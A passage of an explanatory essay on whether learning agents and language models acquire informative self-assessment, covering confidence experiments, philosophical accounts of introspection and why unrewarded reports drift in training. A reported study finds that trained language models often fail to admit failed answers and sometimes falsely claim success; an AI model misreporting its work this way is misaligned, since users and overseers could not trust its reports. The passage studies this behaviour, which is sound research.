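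An agent that is right with probability p gains 2p − 1 on average from betting, so it should bet whenever p is above a half. A confidence of 0.51 earns exactly as much as one of 0.99, although Phua describes the rule as an incentive to match confidence to the probability of being right. The agents learned by imitating a hand-written solver that knew the whole task, not from these rewards. Phua also added a cross-entropy loss, which encouraged graded confidence by comparing c with whether the agent's own intended answer was correct.

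The agent's recurrent network writes to a "workspace" of four memory slots. A self-model compresses 89 numbers, which consist of a summary of the workspace, the network's hidden state, the agent's preferences among actions and two measures of uncertainty. The confidence output reads only the self-model, while the action policy bypasses it and reads the workspace.

Phua measured the quality of the agent's confidence with the type-2 AUROC, which is the probability that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Across 20 agents trained from different random starting points, the average was 0.92. When Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros, without retraining the agents, the AUROC fell to 0.50 in every agent, and the confidence output stayed close to 0.54 on all trials. Accuracy on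 the task fell only from 88.5% to 88.2%.

The experiment shows that an agent can be good at a task while its confidence output is useless. It does not show that confidence needs a self-model, because the agent's architecture nearly guaranteed the result. The self-model was the confidence output's only input, so holding it constant made the output nearly constant too. The policy did not use the self-model, so there was no reason for its performance to drop. The confidence output might have tracked the agent's doubts just as well with a different input.

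Phua reports AUROCs of about 0.50 for agents without a self-model, but only the agents with one received the confidence loss, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the self-model from that of the loss. A test of whether the self-model is necessary would give an agent without one the same loss and let its confidence output read the workspace or the hidden state directly. Some of the side results suggest that a simpler method might have done nearly as well. A standard statistical compression of similar size predicted correctness only about 5 points less well than the self-model did. In one agent whose confidence had failed to become informative, a linear probe on the workspace did better than the self-model. Switching off the workspace while leaving the self-model on also lowered the AUROC to about chance, so the self-model relied on information from the rest of the network.

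Although the lesion tests only whether self-assessment needs a dedicated part, it gives more support to the claim that self-assessment needs a training objective. Phua leaves open whether an agent could learn calibrated confidence from reward alone, without labels for correct answers.

### Making the policy depend on the signal

Phua's agents could report confidence but had no way to act on it. In Xie's agents, the outputs of the self-monitoring modules were available to the policy, but the policy did not use them. This may happen when using the signal is optional.

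These agents lived on a ring-shaped track with food and two predators. Training minimised one combined loss:

L = L_policy + 0.01 L_entropy + 0.1 L_observation + 0.05 L_surprise + 0.05 L_self

The agent's training objective has five terms. The first comes from the reward, the second encourages the agent to keep trying different actions, and the third trains it to predict the next observation. The last two train it to predict its network's own hidden states, one step ahead for surprise and five steps ahead for the self-model. No term compares the confidence output with whether the agent was right about anything. Training could therefore shape that output only through whatever use the network made of it, and the output became nearly constant.

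The collapse is weaker evidence against trained confidence than it first seems, because the designer added a part for confidence but gave it no objective. If anything, it counts slightly against the environmental view, since task reward did not make the existing confidence output informative. The two predictions that did have objectives improved during training, and the self-model learned that the slower parts of the network were easier to predict than the faster ones. Neither improvement led to better survival.

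Xie then rewired the agents so they could not bypass the modules. Low confidence now increased the pressure to explore, surprise above a learned threshold triggered communication between parts of the network, and the self-model's predictions became an input to the policy. The main test was a harder world in which predators alternated between fast and slow phases, some food was poisonous, and observations were noisy. The table gives food eaten per death over 50,000 steps, as the mean and standard deviation across 20 runs.

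| Agent | Food eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Modules added on | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
| Modules connected to decisions | 1.08 ± 0.35 |
| Modules added on, trained on random targets | 0.98 ± 0.30 |
| No modules | 1.03 ± 0.32 |
| No modules, larger network | 1.18 ± 0.40 |

Connecting the modules worked better than merely adding them on, although the difference falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06). Most of the gain seems to come from feeding the self-model's predictions to the policy, which alone brought the ratio to 1.04. Using only confidence gave 0.96, and using only surprise gave 0.94.

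Agents with connected modules did not do significantly better than agents without self-monitoring (p = 0.67), and a plain network of about the same size had the highest average in the table. Connecting the modules also doubled the number of inputs to the policy, so extra capacity may explain some of the improvement over agents that ignored them. Xie suggests that the connection mainly undid harm from the ignored modules, whose losses may have pulled the network away from its task. But the evidence for that harm is not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

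Other systems do depend on a built-in signal. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), a framework for language-model agents, each agent uses its self-assessed confidence to decide whether to hand over a task. Accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points when a fixed confidence value replaced this self-assessment. Without a built-in link between self-assessment and decisions, models can fail to use even real self-knowledge. *MIRROR* (2026) found that language models could identify their stronger and weaker subjects at better than chance but did not act accordingly. Useful self-assessment seems to require both an objective that makes the signal accurate and a decision that depends on it.

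### What the designer put in

The environmental side can accept all of these constructions and still object that they answer a different question. In the maze with a single corridor, the agent should push again whatever it believes about the door. An error predictor that a designer adds with its own loss can still become as accurate there as in the maze with two routes, because its loss doesn't depend on whether the estimate is useful. Its accuracy shows that the designer asked for an estimate and that the agent's data allowed one, but it is no evidence that the environment makes one useful. The same is true of the language models in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, whose training favours accurate self-judgement.

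Success with a built-in signal also doesn't show that no such signal would have formed without it. Wu and Xiao's agents learned to detect their own corrupted messages with no module or objective for doing so, which counts against the strict claim that self-assessment must always be built in or trained. Their result is compatible with a weaker claim, that self-assessment may sometimes emerge, but a designer who needs it to be accurate and to cover the errors that matter should not rely on task reward to produce it. The runs in which the chest-puzzle players never learned to switch tools give this weaker claim some support.

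Testing even the weaker version requires looking for the signal in agents that nobody equipped to have one. Xie compared how well agents survived with and without modules, but did not probe the plain networks for an estimate of their own reliability. The plain networks survived about as well as the agents with modules in a world where the predators' behaviour kept changing and some of the food was poisonous. Xie attributes the modules' failure to their re-encoding, with some loss and delay, information that the hidden state already held. If that is right, the plain networks may already have been tracking what they needed, or the task may not have required them to assess themselves.

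## The case that what emerges is not introspection

Suppose a probe found, in one of Xie's plain networks, an estimate of how often the network's predictions fail, and deleting that estimate changed the agent's choices. This would be an example supporting the environmental view. A sceptic could accept the result and still deny that the agent introspects, arguing that it estimates a hidden quantity from evidence, as it might estimate anything else, and that calling this introspection adds nothing to the explanation.

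### Estimating a state from evidence

In the chest puzzle, a player that reasons correctly picks up the hammer after two failures, and the number of failures, the starting probability and Bayes' rule fully explain why. Saying that the player also looked inward and found its model inadequate adds no further predictions. A cook who stops trusting an oven dial after two burnt loaves reasons in the same way about something outside the cook's mind.

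*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers for the point that judging one's own uncertainty does not require introspection. The essay also imagines a creature that has learned to call out when it sees red. The creature may be responding to the apple in front of it or to a representation of its own experience of redness, and its behaviour does little to show which. Sceptics accept the simpler explanation until evidence rules it out, and a lamp that lights after a run of stuck doors is not enough to do so.

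Self-monitoring is also very common. Zakharova observes in *Missing the Subject* that human bodies monitor themselves to regulate sweating and immune responses, and that a networked heating system monitors itself in much the same way to heat the rooms of a house. Neither involves introspection. If tracking one's own states and acting on the result were enough for introspection, the word would cover all of these cases and no longer distinguish anything.

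If an agent did introspect, one might expect it to be able to report on more than a single state, since people who can attend to a mood can usually attend to a perception or a plan as well. But learning to track its failed door predictions does not help an agent report which action it is about to take. The essay compares this to our early ancestors, who could have evolved a way to tell day from night without also acquiring colour vision. If an agent's reports of doubt extended to states it had never trained on, "introspection" would begin to explain something that error-tracking does not. None of the agents described so far has shown this, though hardly anyone has looked for it.

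### What each account requires

Philosophers disagree about what introspection is, so it helps to compare their accounts using one example agent. Suppose the maze agent keeps a private memory of its last ten predictions, with a 1 for each failure and a 0 for each success. At every step, the network reads this memory and lights the lamp if there are four or more 1s. Suppose also that the network learned this rule and nobody wrote it.

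The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that almost all contemporary philosophers of mind accept. Introspection must aim at knowledge of mental states, and those states must be one's own and either current or just past. The lamp agent roughly meets the timing condition, because its memory goes back only ten steps. It meets the mental-state condition only if the reliability of a world model counts as a mental state. The own-mind condition is harder to judge, because the network's way of counting would work just as well on another agent's errors, but no other agent's errors ever reach the memory. The agent meets this condition if the process includes the wiring that fills the memory, but not if the process is only the counting.

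Many philosophers add further conditions for introspection, though each has opponents. One is that introspection must detect a state that already existed. The lamp agent meets this condition, since its errors come before its report. Another is that introspection must be direct. The agent probably fails this one, because it draws a conclusion from ten pieces of evidence. Some also say that introspection takes a special effort of reflection. The agent fails this condition too because it reads its memory automatically, but philosophers who think conscious experience always involves inner monitoring reject the condition.

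Other accounts emphasize privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer with the same external evidence would lack. Someone watching the maze sees a door stay shut but doesn't see what the agent predicted, so can't tell whether the agent made an error. The agent knows something the watcher doesn't, so it passes this test. But it has no advantage over an engineer who copies out the ten numbers.

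The lamp agent's claim to introspection is strongest on a causal account. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose, for language models, that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. The agent has such a link, because its errors produce the entries and the entries light the lamp. But inference from outward evidence can also meet this standard. Zakharova imagines a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then judges from the text alone whether its writer was anxious. Anxiety muddled the prose, and the muddled prose led to the correct verdict, but a stranger could have reached it in the same way. Jack Lindsey's definition, which *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* also describes, excludes this case by requiring that the causal route stay inside the system and involve a representation of the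 state as a state. The lamp agent's route stays inside, but the lamp doesn't show whether anything in the network represents "a prediction of mine" rather than just a 1 in a list.

François Kammerer and Keith Frankish give a less demanding, "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. It need not represent them as mental. The lamp agent might qualify if it also used the count to choose doors. But they exclude a scientist who works out her own mental states by applying a theory to data about her behaviour. They do not say exactly where such inference ends and introspection begins, which is one of Zakharova's complaints. An agent that applies a threshold to its own record is close to that boundary.

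#### Whose doubt is it?

Zakharova prefers the standard that introspection presents a state as one's own. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, meaning that even a person who is wrong about what they feel can't be wrong about who is feeling it.

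Suppose an experimenter secretly fills the lamp agent's memory with another agent's errors. The lamp then lights for the other agent's failures just as it did for the lamp agent's own. One could conclude that the lamp agent never represented the errors as its own. But Gareth Evans's treatment of a similar case suggests that the unaltered memory could still carry information that is automatically about the agent. If signals from someone else's body reached my brain and I felt an arm move, Evans would say that I was not really sensing my own body, and that ordinary bodily awareness remains immune to error about whose body it is. Either way, Shoemaker's account would not count the agent as introspecting, because it requires a concept of oneself and a concept of the mental state.

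Wu and Xiao tested a simple form of telling self from other. In one version of their experiment, each agent received its own last message and its partner's in random order, without labels. Agents became about 24 percentage points more likely to speak on the next step when the experimenters altered their own message, and 7 points more likely when the experimenters altered their partner's. The agents had learned to tell their own messages from their partner's, whereas the lamp agent never has to tell its own errors from anyone else's. Wu and Xiao's agents could do this by remembering what they had meant to send, which doesn't require a concept of self.

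Zakharova also argues that introspection needs a subject who persists throughout it. Following Jonathan Birch, she says that language models lack one, because only a text record, which the model rereads at each step, connects the parts of a conversation. The lamp agent's list of ten numbers resembles such a record. In a recurrent network that carries its doubt forward in its hidden state, earlier states affect later ones more directly, so this argument is weaker against most of the agents described so far than against language models.

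#### Self-knowledge as interpretation

Carruthers holds that people learn of their own beliefs and desires by interpretation, using the same kinds of evidence they would use for someone else, such as behaviour and circumstances. He makes an exception for inner speech and mental imagery, which he thinks people can introspect. On this view the lamp agent can have self-knowledge without introspection, because it reads a record of how it has done and draws a conclusion. It would be much like a person who infers from a row of missed deadlines that they never believed in the project.

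Wu and Xiao link their experiment to Carruthers because their agents learn what happened to their messages through an input channel. The link is only partial, because the agents check the echo against their intended message, which is in their hidden state. A probe of the hidden state recovered the intended message with perfect accuracy, but recovered the message actually sent only 75% of the time.

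### Subjects and observers

All these accounts depend on words such as "direct" and "own", which a determined defender of introspection can interpret broadly. Research on human self-knowledge offers a test that depends on them much less. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people had to explain their own behaviour, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes.

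In one study, shoppers chose from pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair at the right-hand end about four times as often as the pair at the left, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings and denied that position had mattered. In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, people with a fear of snakes heard sounds they believed were their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up when they saw a warning of an electric shock but not when they saw a snake. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat, yet when asked directly, they did not say they were less afraid. False information about themselves seems to have changed what they did but not what they reported.

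People still explain their behaviour fluently, and sometimes correctly. Nisbett, Wilson and their colleagues asked outside observers what would influence a person in the same situation, and the observers' guesses closely matched the subjects' explanations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups were drawing on shared theories about what makes people act. On their account, when people explain their behaviour correctly, it is only because the theory happens to fit the case.

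This is the sharpest form of the doubt because it turns a dispute about definitions into a comparison of two scores, the subject's accuracy about itself and an observer's accuracy about the subject. Suppose the lamp agent is right about whether its predictions are currently unreliable 80 times out of 100, a watcher who sees only the doors is right 65 times, and an engineer who has the ten entries is right 80 times. The agent's 15-point lead over the watcher then comes from evidence the watcher lacks rather than from a special way of knowing, since the engineer gets the same score by counting.

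A different agent might light its lamp whenever it sees a rusty door, having learned in training that rusty doors tend to stick. Its reports could be quite accurate, but they would rest on a general theory about doors, and anyone who knew the theory could make the same reports without knowing anything about this agent's errors. The agent would be in exactly the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects. The language models whose confidence followed the general difficulty of a question rather than their own knowledge come close to this.

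*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity between subjects and observers confounds this comparison. A subject who knows the cause of a choice and an observer who guesses it correctly will give the same answer, so agreement alone cannot show that the subject was also guessing. The best evidence comes from cases where the truth differs from what an observer would expect, as in the stocking study, where the shoppers missed the real influence. The lamp agent and the engineer are both right, so their agreement shows that the agent needs no special access, but not that it lacks access to its errors.

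Nisbett and Wilson also claimed less than their reputation suggests. They doubted that people know the causes of what they do and think, but allowed that people know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty". The lamp shows only how often predictions have been failing, not why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, write that Nisbett and Wilson's article may be the most cited in the recent study of consciousness, but that they knew of no experimental programme that continued its work. According to Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, Ericsson and Simon modelled how people produce introspective reports and used the model to identify when the reports are reliable.

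### When inference counts as self-knowledge

Defenders of the agent can reply that sceptics fail to distinguish the method from the evidence. The engineer and the agent use the same method, but the engineer had to open up the agent to use it. Even Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who thinks that people learn about their own minds largely by theorising, allows that they have direct access to some first-person evidence. This would explain how they can reach conclusions about themselves while sitting still and silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that complete parity between self-knowledge and knowledge of others is probably impossible to sustain.

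A ban on inference would also exclude much of what people ordinarily call introspection. Gopnik points out that children who have just been tricked into a false belief can't report having held it until about the age when they can attribute false beliefs to other people. In her view, adults feel they know their own beliefs directly because they are too practised to notice the reasoning, just as a chess master seems simply to see a strong move. If she or Carruthers is right, people know most of their own beliefs by interpretation and would fail the directness condition along with the lamp agent.

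The evidence for such theories is disputed, though, and a sceptic can accept them without changing position. Carruthers himself concludes that people do not introspect their beliefs, which weakens the case for human introspection without strengthening the case for the agent's. The reply defends self-knowledge better than it defends introspection. An agent with a private record of its errors can know something about itself that an observer can't, even though the observer could have used the same method. This is a real achievement, but "introspection" is probably too strong a word for it.

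### What would follow for consciousness

Self-monitoring matters to the question of consciousness mainly because some theories make it central. On higher-order theories, as Phua summarises them, a state is conscious only when the system represents itself as being in that state. A self-assessment signal would then be the right sort of thing to look for, but it would have to represent the agent as being in doubt, not just rise and fall with the error rate.

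Other theories give doubt no special place. Global workspace theory identifies consciousness with broadcasting information to many parts of a system, so it would treat an estimate of unreliability the same as an estimate of the distance to the exit. Integrated information theory concerns how far a system integrates information, whatever the information is about. *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (2020) follows a synthesis of such theories that separates having access to information in a workspace from monitoring what the workspace contains, and treats the two as potentially independent. Phua's agents fit that separation because they kept doing their task after losing the part that made their confidence informative.

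Wu and Xiao suspend judgment on whether their agents have experiences, a practice philosophers call epoché, and study only the structures that the agents develop. Several theories of consciousness require a system to represent some process as its own, and Wu and Xiao describe the agents' checking of their own messages as a minimal functional analogue of this. To their knowledge, however, the agents do not satisfy the full requirements of any theory. In attention schema theory, for example, a conscious system has a simplified model of its own attention, whereas these agents accurately monitor their own output.

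Phua goes further and says that his agents are not conscious. His claims concern only access consciousness, the availability of information for report and action, and not subjective experience. But he built the agents around a workspace and a self-model taken from theories of consciousness. Anyone who thinks such a mechanism is sufficient for consciousness, however small it is, would want to know why his agents do not qualify. His judgement that the bare mechanism is not enough is reasonable, but none of his experiments could have established it.

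Nayebi, on the opposite side, conjectures that robust agency brings consciousness with it, though he says explicitly that his theorems about predictive models and memory do not prove this. One of his reasons is that an agent can't predict the results of its actions well without a model of itself. This seems to claim too much. A model of the maze has to give the probability of each next state for each state and action, so it has to include the action of pushing the door, but it need not include how the agent came to push or how far the model's predictions can be trusted. Nayebi also assumes that consciousness is a form of computation. He defends this assumption, but not every theorist accepts it.

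Consciousness might also come in degrees. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues that one can read most leading computational theories as granting very slight consciousness even to simple agents, and that such agents may show trivial forms of higher-order cognition, depending on the details of the theory. On that reading, a self-assessment signal might add a little to an agent's moral claim. Many people, however, tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and an estimate that four predictions in ten have failed is not in itself pleasant or unpleasant. Evidence of genuine introspection would matter more, because it would give us a reason to take a system's reports about its own experience seriously. The lamp gives no such reason, because even if it were right about the agent's errors every time, it would not show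 whether the agent feels anything.

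## Can a report go unrewarded?

In the example, the lamp agent's network is assumed to have learned to light the lamp after four failures in ten. Whether training would produce such a rule depends on how lighting the lamp affects the agent's return.

### The gradient on a lamp

Suppose that in some situation the agent lights the lamp with probability q. The network outputs a number z, called a logit, which becomes a probability through the formula

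q = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Let R₁ be the expected return if the agent lights the lamp and R₀ the expected return if it doesn't, with everything else about the situation the same. The expected return is then

J = qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's weights in the direction that raises J. Since q changes with z at the rate q(1 − q), the gradient on the logit is

dJ/dz = q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀)

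If the lamp affects nothing, R₁ equals R₀ and the gradient is zero in every situation. Training therefore does not teach the agent to light the lamp after a failure rather than after a success.

This is true on average, but not of each update. The algorithm has no access to R₁ and R₀, so it estimates the gradient from sampled attempts. After a bad attempt, it makes whatever the lamp did less likely. Suppose q is 0.9 and the agent gets a penalty of 1 for a stuck door. If the lamp was lit, z falls by 1 − q, or 0.1. If it was dark, z rises by q, or 0.9. The lamp is lit nine times as often as it is dark, so the two effects cancel on average, but they don't cancel exactly in a single run, and z wanders.

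*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) analyses a choice between two actions and finds a selection term, proportional to the difference in average reward, and a random term, which it compares to genetic drift. When the rewards are equal, the selection term vanishes, leaving mainly noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) likewise describes training as a random walk wherever the average gradient is close to zero. In *The problem with DDPG* (2019), a study of one widely used algorithm, a policy that never received any reward quickly settled on its largest or smallest possible action in every state. An observer could learn nothing from a lamp that did the same, because it would always be on or always off.

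### What the payoffs make "unsure" mean

If each report lowers the reward by 0.05, perhaps because the lamp uses energy, then R₁ − R₀ is −0.05 in every situation. The gradient is −0.0125 when q is 0.5 and −0.0045 when q is 0.1, so the agent reports less and less often, but the decline slows. With a learning rate of 1, q drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 270 average updates and takes about 1,900 more to reach 0.01.

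Suppose the lamp also summons help, which is worth 0.10 if the agent's next prediction really does fail. Let f be the probability of failure given everything the agent remembers. Then

R₁ − R₀ = 0.10f − 0.05

and reporting pays only where f is above one half. At the door whose errors cluster, where f is 0.7 after an error and 0.1 otherwise, a report is worth +0.02 in the first case and −0.04 in the second, so training will light the lamp after errors and keep it dark otherwise.

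The threshold is the penalty for reporting divided by the benefit of help. If help were worth 0.60, the agent should report whenever f is above 0.08, and at this door the lamp would always be lit. If help were worth 0.06, the threshold would be 0.83 and the lamp would always be dark. In both cases an observer would learn nothing from the lamp, although the agent would have the same evidence about its errors as before. So the payoffs, rather than the agent's knowledge, determine what "unsure" means. (An animal that gets a small but certain reward for declining a difficult test faces a similar calculation.) Removing the penalty does not solve this, because an agent that sometimes gains by reporting and never loses should always report. Wu and Xiao's small penalty for each message gave their agents a reason to stay silent when they had nothing to correct.

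If the help comes from another learning agent, that agent must also learn to respond to the lamp. Suppose lighting the lamp raises the chance of help by d. The value of a report is then 0.10fd − 0.05, so after an error, when f is 0.7, d has to exceed 0.71 for reporting to increase the agent's reward. Before the helper has learned to watch the lamp, d is near zero and each report loses the agent about 0.05, so the agent may well stop lighting the lamp before the helper learns anything. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* finds the same problem in a guessing game. When the listener barely distinguishes two messages, the speaker's gradient is small and it can reduce its losses by talking less. *Learning Translations* (2024) makes the general point that sending messages can't bring reward until listeners know how to use them.

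Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they don't directly affect payoffs and commit nobody to anything. Games with cheap talk can have a babbling equilibrium, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches to a channel that learning agents ignore. Agents escape it more easily when they share interests. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), cheap talk helped agents divide goods when each received the pair's combined reward. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports largely negative results for self-interested agents. Shared interests may not be enough if the channel is hard to find. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) put a working phone booth in a maze, and agents without a suitable added incentive never found it within the time limit.

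### Why an internal estimate escapes the argument

None of this applies to an estimate that the agent uses to choose its actions. If the agent can avoid the door with clustered errors by taking the side door, which opens with probability 0.6, doing so gains 0.3 after an error and loses 0.3 after a correct prediction. If the agent currently picks each door with probability one half, the gradient on its choice is +0.075 after an error and −0.075 after a correct prediction. The agent can follow both gradients only if its network treats the two situations differently. Training therefore strengthens whatever weights carry information about the last error to the choice of door.

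Reward reaches the estimate through the action that depends on it. Nothing depends on the lamp. Once the network holds a good estimate, a single weight might be enough to connect it to the lamp, but the gradient on that weight is zero however good the estimate is. The environmental view can therefore be right about estimates and wrong about reports. (In the maze with a single corridor, the estimate has no gradient either.)

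### Other ways for a report to gain content

A report with no reward of its own can still be informative, and the best-documented reason is that it shares parameters with the task policy. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on simple games in which both agents saw a new table of payoffs each round, exchanged messages and then acted. The messages carried information about what the sender would do next, but changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest.

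The experimenters then replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, throughout training, so the original could not affect anything. The original messages were still as informative as before. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action, which is zero if the two are unrelated, was 0.20 with or without the scrambling. It was still 0.17 when the message output was not trained. With separate networks for messages and actions, it fell to 0.03. In the middle-sized games, separate networks still gave 0.12, compared with 0.51 for the shared network.

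This happens because a network has to separate situations that call for different actions, and any output that reads the same layer, even through random weights, will tend to differ between them too. Suppose one unit in the maze agent's network is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, because the choice of door requires it. If the lamp reads that unit with a weight of 1.5, it will be lit 82% of the time after errors and 50% of the time otherwise. With a weight of −1.5, it will be lit 18% of the time after errors. Either lamp carries information about the agent's doubt, but whether doubt makes the lamp more or less likely to be lit depends on chance in that run. Lowe and colleagues measured information about actions, not reliability, so extending their result to doubt is an inference. An experimenter can remove the shared layer by giving the report its own network, then check whether the information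 disappears.

Instrumental reward is easy to overlook. If the maze agent can see its own lamp, it can use the lamp as a note to itself, and then the lamp affects the return even when nobody else is watching. Scrambling the lamp's output during training, before anything, including the agent, can receive it, prevents this. Scrambling it only after training is a poorer test because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, a network may fail when an input becomes unfamiliar, even if that input never held anything useful.

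Language models are trained on text in which many people admit that they are stuck, so a model can repeat such admissions without any reward for them. An experimenter can measure how often the model reports doubt before reinforcement learning starts, or can train agents from scratch. Wu and Xiao trained their agents from scratch so that they had no word such as "I" to copy.

Even then, the designer's choices matter. Wu and Xiao made it much easier to learn to detect a corrupted message by supplying the echo, hiding each agent's private fact after the first step so that it had to use its memory, and introducing communication, joint action, corrupted messages and the speaking cost in four successive phases. They also trained a second set of agents with the same architecture and curriculum but a silent echo, and conclude that the self-monitoring depends on the echo. The curriculum and the architecture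 need similar comparisons. The choice of which runs to keep also matters. If a lamp is unrelated to doubt, a test at the usual 5% level will still pass it one time in 20, so among 20 such agents the chance of at least one false success is 64%. Experimenters can address this by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting them all.

### Whether models admit that they failed

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an existing report when reinforcement learning doesn't reward it. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. They first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that ended by admitting failure. They then trained it for 300 steps, rewarding only correct answers, and repeated this in 20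 runs. The main measure was the share of finished but failed attempts in which the model acknowledged the failure.

The experimenters therefore installed the reporting behavior, and they chose the starting model partly because it passed a check on reporting. The study can show whether the behavior lasts without reward, but not whether it would form without reward. The model also reports on an answer it has just given, rather than on its own representation of its surroundings.

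Across runs, the share of puzzles solved ended between 34% and 49%, while the share of failures admitted ended between 26% and 90%, with a standard deviation 3.9 times as large. In a second model family, admissions ranged from 7% to 90%. Admissions varied widely even among runs with the same puzzles and the same start. Splitting the same batches into smaller or larger pieces changes only how the computer rounds its sums, yet admissions ranged from 19% to 85% across six such splits. Feng and colleagues also saved the full state of a run halfway through and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, admissions ended between 11% and 88%.

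A much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, had no training on failure reports. Before reinforcement learning, it never admitted failure unless the prompt asked it to, and when asked, it admitted about 64% of its failures. After reinforcement learning, the rate ranged from 17% to 100% across eight runs by the calibrated measure, though the runs' success at the puzzles also varied a lot.

A model that did not report its error may still have detected it. When the experimenters stopped a failed attempt where a report could begin and inserted only the blank line that preceded reports in the training examples, admissions rose from 71% to 83% and the variation between runs more than halved. Adding a message that the answer had been checked and was wrong produced no further consistent improvement. At least in this format, admitting failure depended more on a learned cue for starting the admission than on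 being given evidence of failure.

#### Rewarding or anchoring the report

In a small test on Countdown, rewarding admissions directly created or restored reporting when the model still produced some reports. On a programming task, reward alone did not bring back accurate failure reports once the model had stopped producing them. The derivation partly explains this difference. At q = 0.001 the gradient is 250 times smaller than at q = 0.5, and a report that is never sampled can't be rewarded, as with the hammer in the chest puzzle.

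Feng and colleagues also tried reference anchoring, which penalises the model for moving away from a frozen copy of its starting self. For each piece of text in a failed but well-formed answer, the penalty is proportional to

exp(r) − r − 1

where r is the logarithm of the probability the frozen copy gives that piece, minus the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it. The penalty is zero if the two agree. If the copy gives a probability of 0.6 and the current model 0.3, it is about 0.31 before scaling.

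On Countdown, anchoring reduced the standard deviation of admissions across runs from 0.19 to 0.09 and left the average roughly unchanged, but the share of puzzles solved fell by 6 percentage points. On a second task, finding shortest paths through small grids, anchoring reduced the spread by about 70%, and success fell by 8 points. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09 and success rose by 7 points. False claims of success also fell in this model, from 27% to 14% of failures.

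### Does the derivation predict the instability?

If the average gradient on a report is zero and only noise moves it, runs should spread out without a consistent trend up or down. This is roughly what happened on Countdown. The starting model reported 68% of its failures. After 300 steps the average was 63%, with ten runs above the starting level and ten below. The standard deviation across runs had grown from 0.06 at step 15 to 0.19.

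Controls with a neutral phrase are also consistent with this. Feng and colleagues added "Thanks for the question" to a random half of the training examples, so that the starting model used it about half the time. After reinforcement learning in which the reward did not depend on the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90%. In another version, a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear. The reward did not depend on this rule either, but 19 of 20 runs still followed it perfectly at the end. So a behaviour can remain stable without reward. Noise has little effect on a behaviour that training has already made nearly certain. With one unit of credit or blame, the typical random change in the logit is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability of the behaviour. This is 0.5 for a behaviour that occurs half the time and only 0.03 for one that occurs 99.9% of the time.

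Blame for failed answers does not seem to be the cause either. A report of failure always belongs to a failed attempt, so in this setup it receives blame whenever other attempts at the same puzzle succeed. In three pairs of runs, shielding the report from this blame raised admissions by 19 points on average, but three larger experiments found no clear effect. The lack of a clear effect is expected if the blame on reports and the blame on silence cancel on average, as in the lamp calculation.

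Other findings don't fit the idea that the report drifts by itself. If each run took independent random steps, its position halfway through would correlate with its final position at about 0.7. The measured rank correlation was 0.14, and its 95% interval reached only 0.56. Anchoring only the 16 pieces of text around the start of the report did not detectably reduce the variation, whereas anchoring the failed reasoning before the report cut it roughly in half. Those 16 pieces made up under 2% of the text, so the penalty on them may have been too weak. But more than 90% of the measured change from the starting model came before the report. Training on the task changes the reasoning that leads up to the report, and most of the instability probably reaches the report this way, through shared parameters. The derivation shows why no reward corrects the report when it shifts.

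R₁ and R₀ were also probably not exactly equal. A model that says it has found no solution usually stops looking, and so loses any chance of finding one. That would slightly lower the expected reward for reporting, and with enough training the model should stop reporting. In three Countdown runs that continued to step 600, admissions fell to 4%, 0% and 0%, although by a broader measure 10% to 22% of failures still included admissions. Admission rates in five equally long runs of the 7-billion-parameter model still ranged from 0% to 92%. Separating the effect of lower reward from drift would require letting the model keep searching after it reports failure.

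## Is the signal about the agent's model or about the world?

Suppose the maze agent lights its lamp at two doors. The random door sticks on half of all pushes, and the agent has pushed it thousands of times. The new door always opens, but the agent has never pushed it and can only guess. The agent gives each door a 50% chance of opening and avoids both if it can. The lamp means that the place is unpredictable in the first case and that the agent's model is unreliable in the second, but an observer who sees only the lamp and the detour can't tell which.

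An agent that has only learned which places in the maze are unpredictable knows nothing about the limits of its model. The chest puzzle has the same ambiguity, since the player's growing doubt could be about what it has learned or only about the lock.

### Splitting uncertainty in two

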